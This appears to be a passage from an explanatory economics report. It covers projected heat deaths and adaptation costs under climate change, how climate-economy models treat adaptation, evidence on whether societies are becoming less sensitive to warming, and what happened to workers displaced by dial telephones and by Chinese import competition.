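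All of these figures are uncertain. For example, the average of 73 extra deaths comes from simulations in which the middle half of results range from 6 to 101 and the median is 42. A few very bad outcomes pull up the average.

To convert the total into money, the researchers started from the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life, $10.95 million, and adjusted it for each region's income and the years of life lost with each death. The harm comes to about 3.2% of world GDP in 2100, and the middle half of the simulations range from a gain of 5.4% to a loss of 9.1%. With moderate emissions, the average loss is 0.6%.

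The researchers also estimated the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide in 2020, counting only deaths from heat and cold. The estimate is $36.6 with high emissions, with a middle range from a benefit of $7.8 to a cost of $73.0, and $17.1 with moderate emissions. These values discount future harm at 2% a year. In the high-emissions case, about two-thirds of the harm comes after 2100, a period for which the researchers had to extrapolate their results.

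Leaving out the cost of adapting raises the high-emissions figure slightly, to $37.7. People in temperate countries will spend less on protection from cold, and because those countries are rich, their savings in dollars outweigh the extra spending elsewhere. The cost of adapting therefore adds to the global harm measured in deaths but slightly reduces it measured in dollars. The cost in dollars is generally positive if researchers value people of all ages equally.

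This forecast is higher than the older ones even though it allows for adaptation. FUND, an earlier model of the climate and the economy, projected 0.33 extra deaths per 100,000 in 2100, less than a two-hundredth of this forecast's 73. The comparison is loose because the two models use different scenarios and treat adaptation differently. But the gap is probably due much more to FUND's health estimates, which came from just 20 cities, mostly in rich and temperate places, than to its assumptions about adaptation.

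### Paying in money or in deaths

The global average hides very different kinds of harm.

| Region, 2100, high emissions | Extra deaths per 100,000 | Cost of adapting, in deaths of equal value | Total harm, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.2 | 10.2 | 1.0% |
| China | 1.4 | 17.7 | 1.9% |
| India | 60.6 | 2.1 | 6.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 121.3 | 10.5 | 8.4% |
| Bangladesh | 213.8 | 34.7 | 18.5% |
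| Pakistan | 322.4 | 53.6 | 27.5% |

Almost all the projected harm from warming to Americans comes from the cost of protection, while 97% of the harm to Indians comes from deaths. Someone who looked only at American death rates in 2100 would conclude that warming had done the country no harm. Warming is projected to raise the death rate in Accra, Ghana, by about 140 per 100,000, or 17% of the current rate, and to lower Berlin's by 15% because winters there become milder.

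Pakistan doesn't fit the simple contrast, since it faces both many heat deaths and high adaptation costs. The dollar total also gives less weight to deaths in poor countries, because the value assigned to a life rises with income. A death in Pakistan therefore adds less to the 3.2% than a death in the United States.

The regional cost estimates look rough. In the projection for the United States, adaptation prevents only 1.8 deaths per 100,000 but costs the equivalent of 10.2. Sensible people would not pay more than five times what protection is worth, so the approximation probably fails there. The contrast between rich and poor doesn't depend on the exact figures, because the gap in deaths is so large.

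### Do people choose sensibly?

Of the two estimates, only the cost of adapting, equivalent to 12 deaths per 100,000, depends on the assumption that people choose sensibly. The researchers estimated the 73 deaths from how people in hotter and richer places actually fare, including any mistakes they make.

Seattle's low rate of air conditioning may reflect careful judgment or just residents' idea of their city as cool. *The Impact of Climate Change on Mortality in the United States* (Deschenes 2022) notes that one of the most severe heat waves on record hit the Pacific Northwest in 2021. If people underestimate the danger, they turn down protection that is worth more than it costs. The revealed-preference method then takes their mistake as evidence that protection is expensive and overstates the cost of adapting.

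Credit raises a similar problem. The researchers assumed that anyone can rent an air conditioner in a perfectly competitive market, with no large upfront payment. In practice, a family that wants an air conditioner but can't borrow the money looks the same in the data as a family that doesn't think one is worth buying. In a 2024 review of adaptation research, Tamma Carleton and a different group of colleagues describe evidence that poor households lack some protection worth having. In Mexico, for example, heat and cold became less deadly after the government gave low-income households better access to health care in the early 2000s.

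The projection of 73 deaths per 100,000 is based on the assumption that people in poor countries will face much the same obstacles to adapting as people with similar incomes and climates have faced in the past. A government that removes some of those obstacles could lower the number, so the forecast depends partly on unstated assumptions about policy.

By 2100 many regions will be hotter than any place in the death records. The researchers tested whether this mattered by holding the curve flat beyond the observed temperatures, and then by letting it rise in a straight line. Neither change made much difference, which is reassuring about the shape of the curve, but the tests can't show whether protection that works today will still work in longer and hotter heat waves. The 2024 review notes that extreme heat could make hospital care less effective or spoil medicines that need refrigeration,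 though hospitals may adapt too.

The records also include few of the world's poorest places. When the team tested the model on data from India, which they had not used to build it, its predictions were somewhat low. However, the projection does not account for migration to cooler countries or for a breakthrough that makes cooling much cheaper, and either would reduce the harm.

### Cooling that harms other people

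Even a wealthy, fully informed household has little reason to consider the harm its air conditioner does to others. Deschenes estimated this harm for the United States by comparing 2011, which had many hot days, with 2004, which had few.

Extra household electricity on hot days cost about $357 million, only 0.2% of what Americans spend on electricity at home each year. The extra pollution from power plants on those days did about $7.9 billion of damage, or 22 times as much. About $5.4 billion of this came from nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide, which mainly harm people's health, often in counties downwind of the plants. The rest came from carbon dioxide, whose damage Deschenes valued at $50 a ton.

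Adaptation was still worthwhile on these figures. In the same comparison, Deschenes estimated that the fall in Americans' sensitivity to heat since 1960–1988 prevented about 8,300 deaths. At the Environmental Protection Agency's value per life, those lives are worth around $90 billion, more than ten times the damage from pollution. Better medicine and other changes caused part of the fall, so the margin for cooling alone is smaller.

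The estimate of 85 deaths per 100,000 probably leaves out most of the local pollution damage. In theory, the model treats each region as a single decision-maker who would consider harm to neighbors, but real buyers of air conditioners mostly don't, and pollution crosses regional borders. The estimate should miss less of the damage from carbon dioxide, because a high-emissions scenario should already include the emissions from running air conditioners. Deschenes used the mix of fuels that American power plants burned between 2000 and 2018, but cooling would do much less harm to others on a grid with little coal or gas, so the cost of this kind of adaptation depends partly on how quickly countries clean up their electricity.

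## Whole-economy climate models and the evidence on whether societies are adapting

Studies of crops and heat deaths each cover one kind of harm, but a government needs a total for the whole economy to put a price on carbon. During the 2010s the US government used three models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The three models, Nordhaus's DICE, Richard Tol's FUND and Chris Hope's PAGE, treat adaptation very differently.

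### Adaptation in DICE, FUND and PAGE

DICE has no separate term for adaptation. Diaz and Moore, in *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts*, a 2017 review, explain that its damage curve allows for adaptation only to the extent that the estimates behind the curve did. A user can't tell how much that is. (AD-DICE, the variant described earlier, separates the two.)

FUND covers 14 kinds of harm in 16 regions. For coasts, it compares the cost of sea walls with the cost of retreat, assuming perfect knowledge of how far the sea will rise. Adaptation can cut coastal losses, including the cost of protection, by more than half. FUND also adjusts farm losses for adaptation, using numbers described in its documentation as educated guesses.

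FUND's most important assumption is that a country's vulnerability changes as it grows richer, which its developers call dynamic vulnerability. For example, better health care protects people from insect-borne diseases, and farming becomes a smaller part of the economy. But some harms grow, since larger populations strain water supplies and city dwellers suffer more from heat. FUND also counts lower heating bills and the boost that carbon dioxide gives to crops, and it projects a net benefit to the world from warming of up to about 2.5°C.

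PAGE has two kinds of adaptation. One raises the warming a region can tolerate without loss, and the other removes a fixed percentage of the remaining loss. The modeler sets both in advance, regardless of how severe the warming becomes, so adaptation offsets a smaller share of the harm at higher temperatures. Suppose each degree of warming costs 1% of income, and adaptation makes the first 2°C harmless and removes 30% of the rest. Adaptation then cuts the loss at 3°C from 3% to 0.7%, a 77% reduction, but cuts the loss at 5°C from 5% to 2.1%, a 58% reduction. Above 3°C, PAGE also adds the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, which makes its losses climb steeply.

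In DICE and PAGE, 4°C of warming causes damage of about 4% of world output, compared with about 1% in FUND. In a short 2017 article, reproduced by Rising (2024) in *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change*, Diaz and Moore gave DICE and PAGE an income effect equivalent to FUND's, and separately switched the effect off in FUND. When all three models treated income the same way, the gap between them at 4°C shrank by a factor of about three.

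Removing the explicit adaptation from FUND and PAGE had a much smaller effect. This is partly because the test used a curve that relates damage to temperature. The sea rises slowly and coastal damage depends only loosely on the current temperature, so the curve barely reflects the effect of sea walls. Even so, the assumption that changed these forecasts most was that richer societies suffer less from the same warming, which the modelers did not class as adaptation. Income also accounted for most of the fall in projected heat deaths.

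Other evidence supports the direction of this effect. VoxDev's 2026 review, *Climate adaptation*, reports that higher incomes also reduce economic losses from floods. The size of the effect in FUND is less certain because it comes from comparisons between richer and poorer places and from older publications. The National Academies' *Damages Module*, part of a 2017 review for the US government, noted that all three models drew on research from the 1990s and early 2000s.

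Estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen since Nordhaus's first model, which estimated it at $5 a ton, increasing to $20 by 2100. Bilal and Stock (2025), in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*, cite a survey of recent estimates that range from $100 to $240, with some above $1,000. They attribute the increase to a wider range of harms and to evidence that the effects of heat persist. How long the effects persist depends partly on how well economies recover. Moore and Diaz showed in 2015 that the same data on hot years gave $33 a ton if warming lowers the level of output, but $220 if it lowers growth, because the losses then compound.

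### Has an extra degree become less harmful?

If societies are adapting, one more degree of warming should do less harm now than it did in the 1970s. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, tested this on 21 outcomes, including crop yields, deaths, crime, civil conflict and economic output. They required at least 20 years of data on each outcome and estimated separately for each decade how it responded to the weather.

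As in the crop studies, the harm from a single hot year reflects only the adjustments people can make quickly. If they buy air conditioners afterwards, heat should do less harm in later decades.

For outcomes with a curved response, such as the U-shaped curve for deaths, Burke and colleagues calculated the total sensitivity, which is the average effect of one extra degree across all the temperatures that people experience:

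total sensitivity = sum over all temperatures of (share of days at that temperature × effect of one more degree there)

This average can change because people respond differently to the same weather, or because they face different weather after moving or after the climate warms. Burke and colleagues call the first "changing responses" and the second "changing exposures". An invented country with a 100-day year shows the difference. Negative numbers are deaths prevented.

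| Situation | Cold days | Hot days | Effect of 1°C more on a cold day | Effect of 1°C more on a hot day | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | −2 | +5 | −60 |
| People buy air conditioners | 80 | 20 | −2 | +4 | −80 |
| People move to hotter regions | 70 | 30 | −2 | +5 | +10 |
| Both | 70 | 30 | −2 | +4 | −20 |

In the last row, each hot day has become less dangerous, but an extra degree of warming now prevents 20 deaths instead of 60. A researcher who looked only at hot days would conclude that the country had adapted, even though its total sensitivity to warming has worsened.

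An extra degree of warming still prevents more American deaths than it causes, because cold days far outnumber hot ones. But Burke and colleagues found that this benefit is disappearing quickly, partly because the population has grown in warm places and partly because hot days have become deadlier again. The number of deaths from a 30°C or 35°C day fell through the 2000s and then rose, and in the latest decade it was only slightly below its level in the 1970s and 1980s. Deschenes credited falling sensitivity with saving 8,300 lives, but some of that gain may since have been lost.

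Across the 21 outcomes, sensitivity fell in six, rose in five and showed no statistically significant change in ten.

| Change in sensitivity | Number of outcomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 6 | US corn yields, EU wheat yields, EU deaths, US incomes, US violent crime, US deaths from injuries |
| Rose | 5 | Brazilian soybean and corn yields, civil conflict in Africa, US suicides |
| No significant change | 10 | Most other crops, worldwide farm productivity |

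Even the six improvements are mixed. US corn became less sensitive early in the period but has improved little recently, and the gains for US crime and injuries have stalled or begun to reverse. In Europe, hot weeks became less deadly and cold weeks became more deadly. Both changes lower the harm from an extra degree, so both count as progress on this measure, even though the second is harmful in itself. France became much less vulnerable to heat after the deadly heat wave of 2003, but only enough to match the rest of Europe.

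Burke and colleagues stress that the ten inconclusive results do not show that nothing changed. The margins of error are wide enough to allow meaningful improvement, meaningful deterioration or neither. The claim in a *New York Times* column on the study that vulnerability had not improved at all on three-quarters of the impacts therefore goes further than the results. The study supports a narrower claim, that there is little sign of large, general progress.

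Constant sensitivity also doesn't prove that people are failing to adapt. If people buy only the protection that is worth its cost, sensitivity should change only when the costs or benefits of protection do. Some choices raise sensitivity for good reasons. For example, American farmers now plant corn more densely, which increases the average harvest but also the loss in a drought. Burke and colleagues still think that current protection is probably too low, because the losses are so large and other research finds that poor information and lack of credit hold people back.

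Their results also matter for projections, like the one for heat deaths, that assume a warming region will come to respond to heat as already hot places do. Those places may have taken generations to become less sensitive. If so, a newly hot region could eventually adapt as well, but long after the few decades the forecast assumes.

### Falling death rates and rising harvests

The climate scientist Patrick Brown thinks this is the wrong way to judge adaptation. He considers a society to be adapting if its outcomes stay the same while the climate warms, and calls it "super-adaptation" if they improve. Burke and colleagues found that Brazilian soybeans had become more sensitive to heat, but Brazil's soybean yields have tripled since the 1960s. Brown illustrates the dispute with these figures, in tonnes per hectare.

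| Decade | Normal season | Season 1°C hotter | Loss | Loss as share of normal yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1.50 | 1.42 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 2010s | 3.00 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 11% |

A hot season now yields 88% more than one did in the 1970s, and Brown is right that nobody would describe this as growing misery. But the table contradicts Brown's claim that heat is more damaging only relative to a rising average. The loss from an extra degree has quadrupled in tonnes as well as doubled as a percentage.

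Brown has a stronger case on natural disasters. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) divides deaths by the number of people exposed to each hazard, and economic losses by the output exposed. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the global death rate fell 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly fivefold. Population growth can't explain these falls, because the measure adjusts for it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones, although their death rate is still 4.4 times as high, according to ClimateChangePost (2019).

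The disaster records mostly count direct, immediately visible harm. Burke and colleagues counted American deaths for 15 years after each tropical cyclone, including those that may follow from lost income or disrupted health care, and found little change since the 1950s. Better warnings and stronger buildings could save many people on the day of a storm without preventing many of the later deaths. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies cover different places, but it suggests that total harm has fallen less than disaster deaths have.

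In 2026 Brown, Matthew Burgess, Matthew Kahn and Roger Pielke Jr. made a broader argument, which Burgess summarizes in Guided Civic Revival's *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*. They split the trend in an outcome into parts:

trend = (sensitivity to climate × speed of climate change) + (sensitivity to income × growth in income per person) + everything else

They find that the income term is often at least ten times as large as the climate term. For example, if development raises crop yields by 1.5% a year and warming lowers them by 0.1%, yields grow by 1.4%. If crops became twice as sensitive to heat, yields would still grow by 1.3%. Burgess therefore argues that growth matters more, while accepting that sensitivity may be increasing.

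The disagreement is partly about what counts as adaptation. Pielke (2026), in *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, quotes the paper's definition, under which adaptation is any change that improves a climate-sensitive outcome, "regardless of intent". Burke and colleagues also count changes made for other reasons, such as air conditioners bought for comfort, but only if the change reduces the harm from a given shock. The World Bank's *How should we measure climate adaptation?* explains why with the example of students taking exams in the heat. Air conditioning might raise scores, but to show that it is an adaptation to heat, researchers have to find that it makes scores fall less on hot days.

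The better measure depends on the forecast. A forecast of whether the world will have enough grain in 2050 should start from the trend in yields, where development probably matters most. Estimating the harm from warming requires a comparison with a cooler world. The rising trend does not help with that, because fertilizer that adds the same amount to every harvest does not change the loss from a hot year.

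Burgess objects that such comparisons make little sense because economic development causes both the higher yields and the emissions. This is a fair criticism of comparisons with a rich modern world that never burned fossil fuels. It applies much less to the social cost of carbon, which measures the harm from emitting one more ton in the existing economy.

### A simulated past without climate change

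Dietz and Lanz (2025), in *Growth and adaptation to climate change in the long run*, estimated what adaptation has already achieved. They fitted a model of the world economy to data from 1960 to 2015, then reran it without climate change. The difference between the two runs is the effect of climate change, including people's responses to it.

| Loss of output in 2020 | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
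|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Rest of the economy | 0.5% | 5.3% |

Adaptation removed about 60% of the farm loss, mainly through more research and investment in farming, which left farm technology 7.9% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. But people need food and can't easily replace it with other goods, so workers and capital that would have moved to factories and services stayed in farming, and the loss elsewhere grew tenfold. Dietz and Lanz put the overall cost of climate change from 1960 to 2020 at 5.5% of consumption.

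These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The 9.6% is an input taken from crop research, where it ranges from a 1.8% gain to a 26.6% loss, and the estimate of overall harm ranges from a small benefit to 15.3%. The model also assumes that workers and capital can move between industries at no cost and that everyone knows the future perfectly. In the model, climate change leads an additional 2.4% of the world's workforce to do farm research, far more people than actually work in agricultural science. That share makes more sense as a measure of all efforts to improve farming.

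Dietz and Lanz acknowledge an apparent contradiction between models like theirs and statistical studies such as Burke and Emerick's, which found little long-run adaptation in American corn and soybeans. They point out that the statistical studies cover shorter periods and fewer crops, and that real farmers, unlike those in the model, are unsure whether adapting will pay.

Some of the contradiction also comes from what each side measures. In the model, climate change reduces farm productivity by a proportion that depends only on the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. People adapt by putting more effort into farming and inventing better methods, which makes up for the loss but doesn't change that proportion. A test like Burke and colleagues', applied to farm productivity in this simulated world, would find constant sensitivity and no adaptation. Constant sensitivity in the real world is therefore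 compatible with a great deal of costly adjustment, but it doesn't show that the adjustment took place. Dietz and Lanz infer the adjustment from their model and can't observe a world without climate change.

### Learning from repeated disasters

Hong, Ng and Xu (2025), in *The Return to Adaptation in a Changing Climate*, looked for adaptation within each country over time. Cyclones and extremely hot summers tend to come in clusters, so another is more likely soon after one strikes. If people learn from this, they should be better prepared during a cluster, and each new disaster should do less damage.

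Using data from 1980 to 2019, the researchers estimated how much risk each country would have perceived each year, based on its past disasters. They found that disasters reduced economic growth less when perceived risk was high. Without this adaptation, they estimate, average income in 2019 would have been 6.5% lower in countries exposed to cyclones and 4% lower in those facing extreme heat. By 2050 the shortfall would reach 13–15%.

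A second storm might also do less damage because the first had already destroyed the weakest buildings. To rule this out, Hong and colleagues compared countries and found that the reduction in damage was largest where one disaster best predicted the next. This pattern suggests that societies learned from the first disaster, unless those countries differ in some other way that also limits damage.

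This is harder to reconcile with Burke and colleagues, who also studied cyclones and economic growth worldwide and found no sign that the damage had declined, and that it may even have risen. They added up losses over the 15 years after each storm, whereas Hong and colleagues focus on growth around the time of the disaster, so preparation may reduce the immediate losses more than the later ones. Countries may also prepare less between clusters of disasters, which would leave little improvement from one decade to the next. Neither study settles the question. By Hong and colleagues' account, countries gain the least from adaptation when one disaster gives little warning of the next.

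## Telephone operators and factory towns: what happened to displaced workers

Workers who lose an occupation to a machine or to cheap imports usually go through it only once, so they cannot use one loss to prepare for the next, as people in cyclone-prone countries can with storms. Economists have followed two such groups of Americans for a decade or more, the telephone operators of the 1920s and 1930s and the factory workers who faced a surge of imports from China after 2000. They have also studied the younger people who would have done the same work next, who fared quite differently.

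### One city at a time

In 1920 operators, usually young women, connected most telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard to join subscribers' lines. About 2% of working women in the United States had this job, and many more held it at some point because turnover was as high as 40% a year. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

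The system became harder to run as it grew, because the thousandth subscriber in a city adds 999 possible connections. In 1917, engineers at AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, began recommending mechanical switching in large cities. Customers would get a telephone with a dial, and each turn of the dial would move switches at the exchange until the two lines were connected. In records from the 1910s, AT&T projected that large cities would need up to 80% fewer operators.

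That forecast of lost jobs was about right. When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could also study how the loss affected women's employment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939, so it gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the switch.

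Using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, the researchers dated the switch in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people. They compared these with almost 2,600 cities of similar size that still had no dial service in 1940:

effect of automation = change in cities that switched − change over the same years in cities that had not

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as the spread of high schools. The result would be wrong if AT&T had picked cities where work for women was already growing. But population explained AT&T's choices far better than anything else the researchers measured, and they adjusted for it. Women's employment had also been changing at similar rates in both groups before the switch.

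### The women already at the switchboards

Women are difficult to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators over ten years using a genealogy website where people link their ancestors' census records. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age, race and family circumstances in the same neighborhood, which separates the effect on operators from other changes in the city.

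| Age at the start | Still an operator ten years later, without automation | Change due to automation | Change in the share with any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | About 17% | −5 points | −3 points (not statistically significant) |
| 21–25 | About 25% | −8 points | −3 points (not statistically significant) |
| 26 and over | About 40% | −12 points | −7 points |

Most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, so relatively few of them lost a long career to automation. The older women were more likely to have made the job a career, and they lost the most. Among them, the share with any job fell more than half as much as the share working as operators.

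Operators who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable women to end up in a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less than they would have without automation. The 5% figure uses each occupation's median pay in 1940, so it misses any loss of pay within an occupation. Only about one operator in a hundred moved to another job at the telephone company. Some older operators moved to another city, which is surprising because few people then expected women to have long careers.

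A small survey published in 1933 by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor found a similar pattern among 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after the job losses, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27 had neither been rehired nor found other work. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and now earned less. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find the women jobs, an early example of planned adaptation.

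### The women who came next

Feigenbaum and Gross then looked at white, American-born women aged 16–25 in each later census, the group from which AT&T had mainly hired. Automation removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of this group. A forecast that assumed no one would adapt by finding other work would have predicted that the share of the group with a job would fall by 0.66 percentage points. The estimated change was a rise of 0.03 points.

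The margin of error is wide, though, from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so the data can't quite exclude the possibility that every lost job left one more young woman out of work. The estimated shifts between occupations make this unlikely. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5, in restaurants by 0.8, and in beauty parlors by 0.1. Together these gains almost equal the loss.

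The quality of the new jobs depended on age. Women aged 21–25 moved mostly into secretarial work, which paid about as well as switchboard work. Those aged 16–20 more often waited on tables, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

Feigenbaum and Gross tested several possible explanations for the new jobs. They found no sign that wages fell in the cities that switched, which could have made employers willing to hire everyone, but the wage data are poor and would not have shown a fall of up to 10%. The would-be operators did not push other groups of workers out of secretarial or restaurant work. Cheaper or faster telephone service can't explain the new jobs either, since telephone companies usually raised their rates after the switch, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone.

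The explanation that fits best is that employers found new uses for workers they could now hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from industries that had not previously employed secretaries or typists in that city. For example, a doctor who had always wanted someone to take notes on patients no longer had to outbid the telephone company. The evidence is indirect, and it supports this explanation for secretaries but not for waitresses.

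How well workers adjusted also depended on the local economy. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after the switch to dial, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Cities dominated by manufacturing, where most jobs went to men, also adjusted less well. A forecast based on the national average, that young women would easily find other work, would have been wrong about these places.

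The telephone case also involved a small and slow change. Operators made up a few percent of young working women, and dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange closed in 1978. In separate research on the company, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the close ties between call switching and almost everything else AT&T did, so the company had to reorganize before it could benefit from the machines. Job losses came suddenly in each city, but the country had decades to adjust. The operators were also white and mostly high school graduates, and many employers were eager to hire them. AT&T didn't hire Black operators until after 1940, and the study can't show how women with fewer alternatives would have coped.

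### What economists expected from trade with China

The second case is larger. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes immense pressure on factories in communities that depended on manufacturing. China's share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007, then leveled off.

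Many economists had expected only modest harm because the trade models of the time assumed that workers adjust quickly and almost completely. Workers who lost jobs in one industry would move to another, and people would leave struggling towns for better ones. The loss would then spread across the country as slightly lower pay for less-educated workers, and no single place would suffer very much. The crop modelers had made the opposite assumption, that farmers never adjust.

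Before Chinese imports surged, research from the 1990s had already found that workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to have permanently lower earnings, and that people with less education rarely left declining areas. From 2013 onwards, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that factory jobs disappeared in the towns that competed with Chinese goods, and that for years other local employers did not make up the difference. Researchers have since found similar local effects in Germany, Spain, France, Britain and several other countries.

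### Measuring a town's exposure

The method depends on the fact that industries cluster. Autor and his co-authors divide the country into commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and calculate:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a share of the US market for that industry)

Suppose 10% of jobs in one zone are in furniture factories, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by an amount equal to 30% of the US furniture market. If the zone makes nothing else that competes with imports, its exposure is 0.10 × 30, or 3 points. A zone with 1% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 0.3 points, even though its shops sell the same imported furniture.

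Imports from China might also have risen because Americans were buying more furniture overall, which would have helped American factories too. To exclude this, the researchers used only the part of the import growth they could predict from China's sales to eight other rich countries. Growth shared across those countries comes mostly from China's own rise as a manufacturer.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, combined this measure with payroll, tax and census records that follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They could therefore ask separately whether a place recovered and whether the people who had worked there did. Earlier studies had mostly treated these as one question.

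### More jobs and a lower employment rate

The results compare a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average (a typical amount by which zones differ) with an average zone.

| Effect of higher exposure | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
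| Share of working-age residents with a job, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Factory jobs kept disappearing for more than a decade after Chinese imports had leveled off. The loss of 1.4 jobs is about one in seven of the factory jobs an average zone had in 2000. Other employers had replaced roughly 60% of the lost jobs by 2010 and far more than all of them by 2019. By job counts alone, these places looked in 2019 as if they had done better than the rest of the country, though data ending in 2010 would have suggested that they were not recovering.

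The employment rate in the last row can fall even as the number of jobs rises, if the working-age population grows faster. For example, if a zone with 1,000 working-age residents, 700 of them employed, gains 21 jobs and 45 working-age residents, it has 721 jobs for 1,045 people, and its employment rate falls from 70% to 69%. The working-age population grew about 3–5% more in the exposed zones than elsewhere, which is enough to produce this pattern. The fall in the employment rate was statistically significant in 2010, but the 2019 estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant.

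The additional workers were mostly newcomers to the labor market. Some had been under 18 in 2000, and others were immigrants taking their first recorded job in the United States. The groups that gained most were US-born Hispanic workers, college-educated immigrants (mainly Asian), and women. The new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs that paid what the bottom third of workers had earned in 2000, and only 6% in jobs that paid what the top third had earned.

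Factory towns were recovering with a different workforce, and the net losses fell on US-born white and Black workers without college degrees. Black workers held only about 9% of factory jobs in 2000, but those without degrees bore nearly as large a share of the net losses as white workers without degrees.

### Why the original workers did not move

Factory workers moving into other local work accounted for less than 6% of the growth in other jobs. More than half of the decline in factory employment came from young people who never took factory jobs. Like the young women who became typists instead of telephone operators, they started their careers in other work.

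The forecasts had also relied on people moving away, but workers in the exposed zones became less likely to take a job in another zone. Migration still shrank the local workforce, only because the number of people moving in from other zones fell by even more.

Autor and colleagues offer several explanations for why workers stayed, without choosing between them. Moving costs money, and people have family and friends nearby. Public benefits and cheaper housing in a declining town also give people a reason to stay. The places a furniture worker might move to may also have lost factories. Each explanation would affect a forecast differently. A relocation grant would help workers who couldn't afford to move but do little for someone whose alternatives were all in decline.

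The researchers then followed the people who had been working in factories in 2000. By 2010, the share with a job was about 1 percentage point lower in a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average than in an average zone. That gap had mostly closed by 2019, but the workers were in different jobs.

| Where factory workers from 2000 were in 2019 | Effect of higher exposure, in percentage points |
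|---|---|
| Factory job in the same zone | −1.2 |
| Job in another zone | −1.6 |
| Job outside manufacturing in the same zone | +2.5 |

Their pay recovered less well than their employment did. In the working-paper version of the study, Autor and colleagues found that these workers did not fully make up their lost earnings. Those who started in the lowest-paid third of American workers became less likely to reach the top third. Those in the middle third also became less likely to rise and more likely to fall to the bottom, and the ones who kept their factory jobs became much less likely to be promoted to better pay. Workers who started in the top third fell behind for a decade and then nearly caught up.

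The employment gap may also have closed less than the study suggests. It counts people only until they turn 65, so anyone over 45 in 2000 is excluded by 2019. A machinist who lost a job at 52 and never worked again counts as out of work in 2010 but is left out of the 2019 figures. The telephone study, which had no upper age limit in its follow-up, found the largest losses among older workers.

The harm can extend beyond employment. Autor and colleagues cite research up to 2007 linking import competition to more child poverty, more crime and more deaths from risky behavior. These effects can outlast the job losses that caused them.

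### Help for workers, and gains elsewhere

It would be useful to know how much of the loss public assistance made up. *Places versus people* can't answer this, because its data record unemployment benefits imperfectly, and Autor and colleagues accept that benefits may have played an important part. They mention two kinds of help that research supports to different degrees:

- **Tariffs.** Recent studies provide little support for them as a way to help struggling regions, and they appear not to have reduced local joblessness.
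- **Investment in struggling places.** Subsidies can make people better off under the right conditions, but researchers have barely tested whether they soften the effects of foreign competition.

Few factory workers moved into the growing local industries, a pattern retraining would have to overcome. Hospitals and schools were hiring, but more than 95% of the net gain in jobs in exposed zones went to college graduates. Retraining a textile worker for restaurant work would usually have led to a lower-paid job. So the economists who expected little from retraining under rapid AI progress were not obviously too pessimistic.

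Local governments were also less able to help, because import competition reduced their tax revenue and they cut public services. The towns that most needed planned adaptation had the least money for it, so it is hard to rely on local institutions to deal with this harm.

The country as a whole also gained from the trade. Chinese goods lowered prices for consumers everywhere, including in the towns that lost factories, and some American firms bought cheaper parts. In Japan, where manufacturers imported many Chinese components and exported more in return, regions that specialized in the affected industries gained jobs. Germany's losses were limited because it sold far more to China.

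Estimates of the national gain have the same weakness as estimates of climate damage. The local comparison shows only that exposed zones did worse than others, and it misses anything that affected all of them, such as lower prices. To get a national total, economists put the local results into a model of the whole economy, which has to assume how easily people change industries, move house or stop working. Autor and colleagues say their evidence favors models in which few people move and joblessness lasts. A model with more mobile workers spreads the losses more evenly and makes them look temporary.

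The gains and losses also fall on different people. In an invented example, 300 million consumers each gain $50 a year and a million workers each lose $10,000 a year. The gains total $15 billion and the losses $10 billion, so the country is $5 billion a year better off, but the workers are much poorer unless someone transfers part of the gain to them. A forecast of national income would show only the $5 billion net gain.

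### Forecasting for a place, a generation or a person

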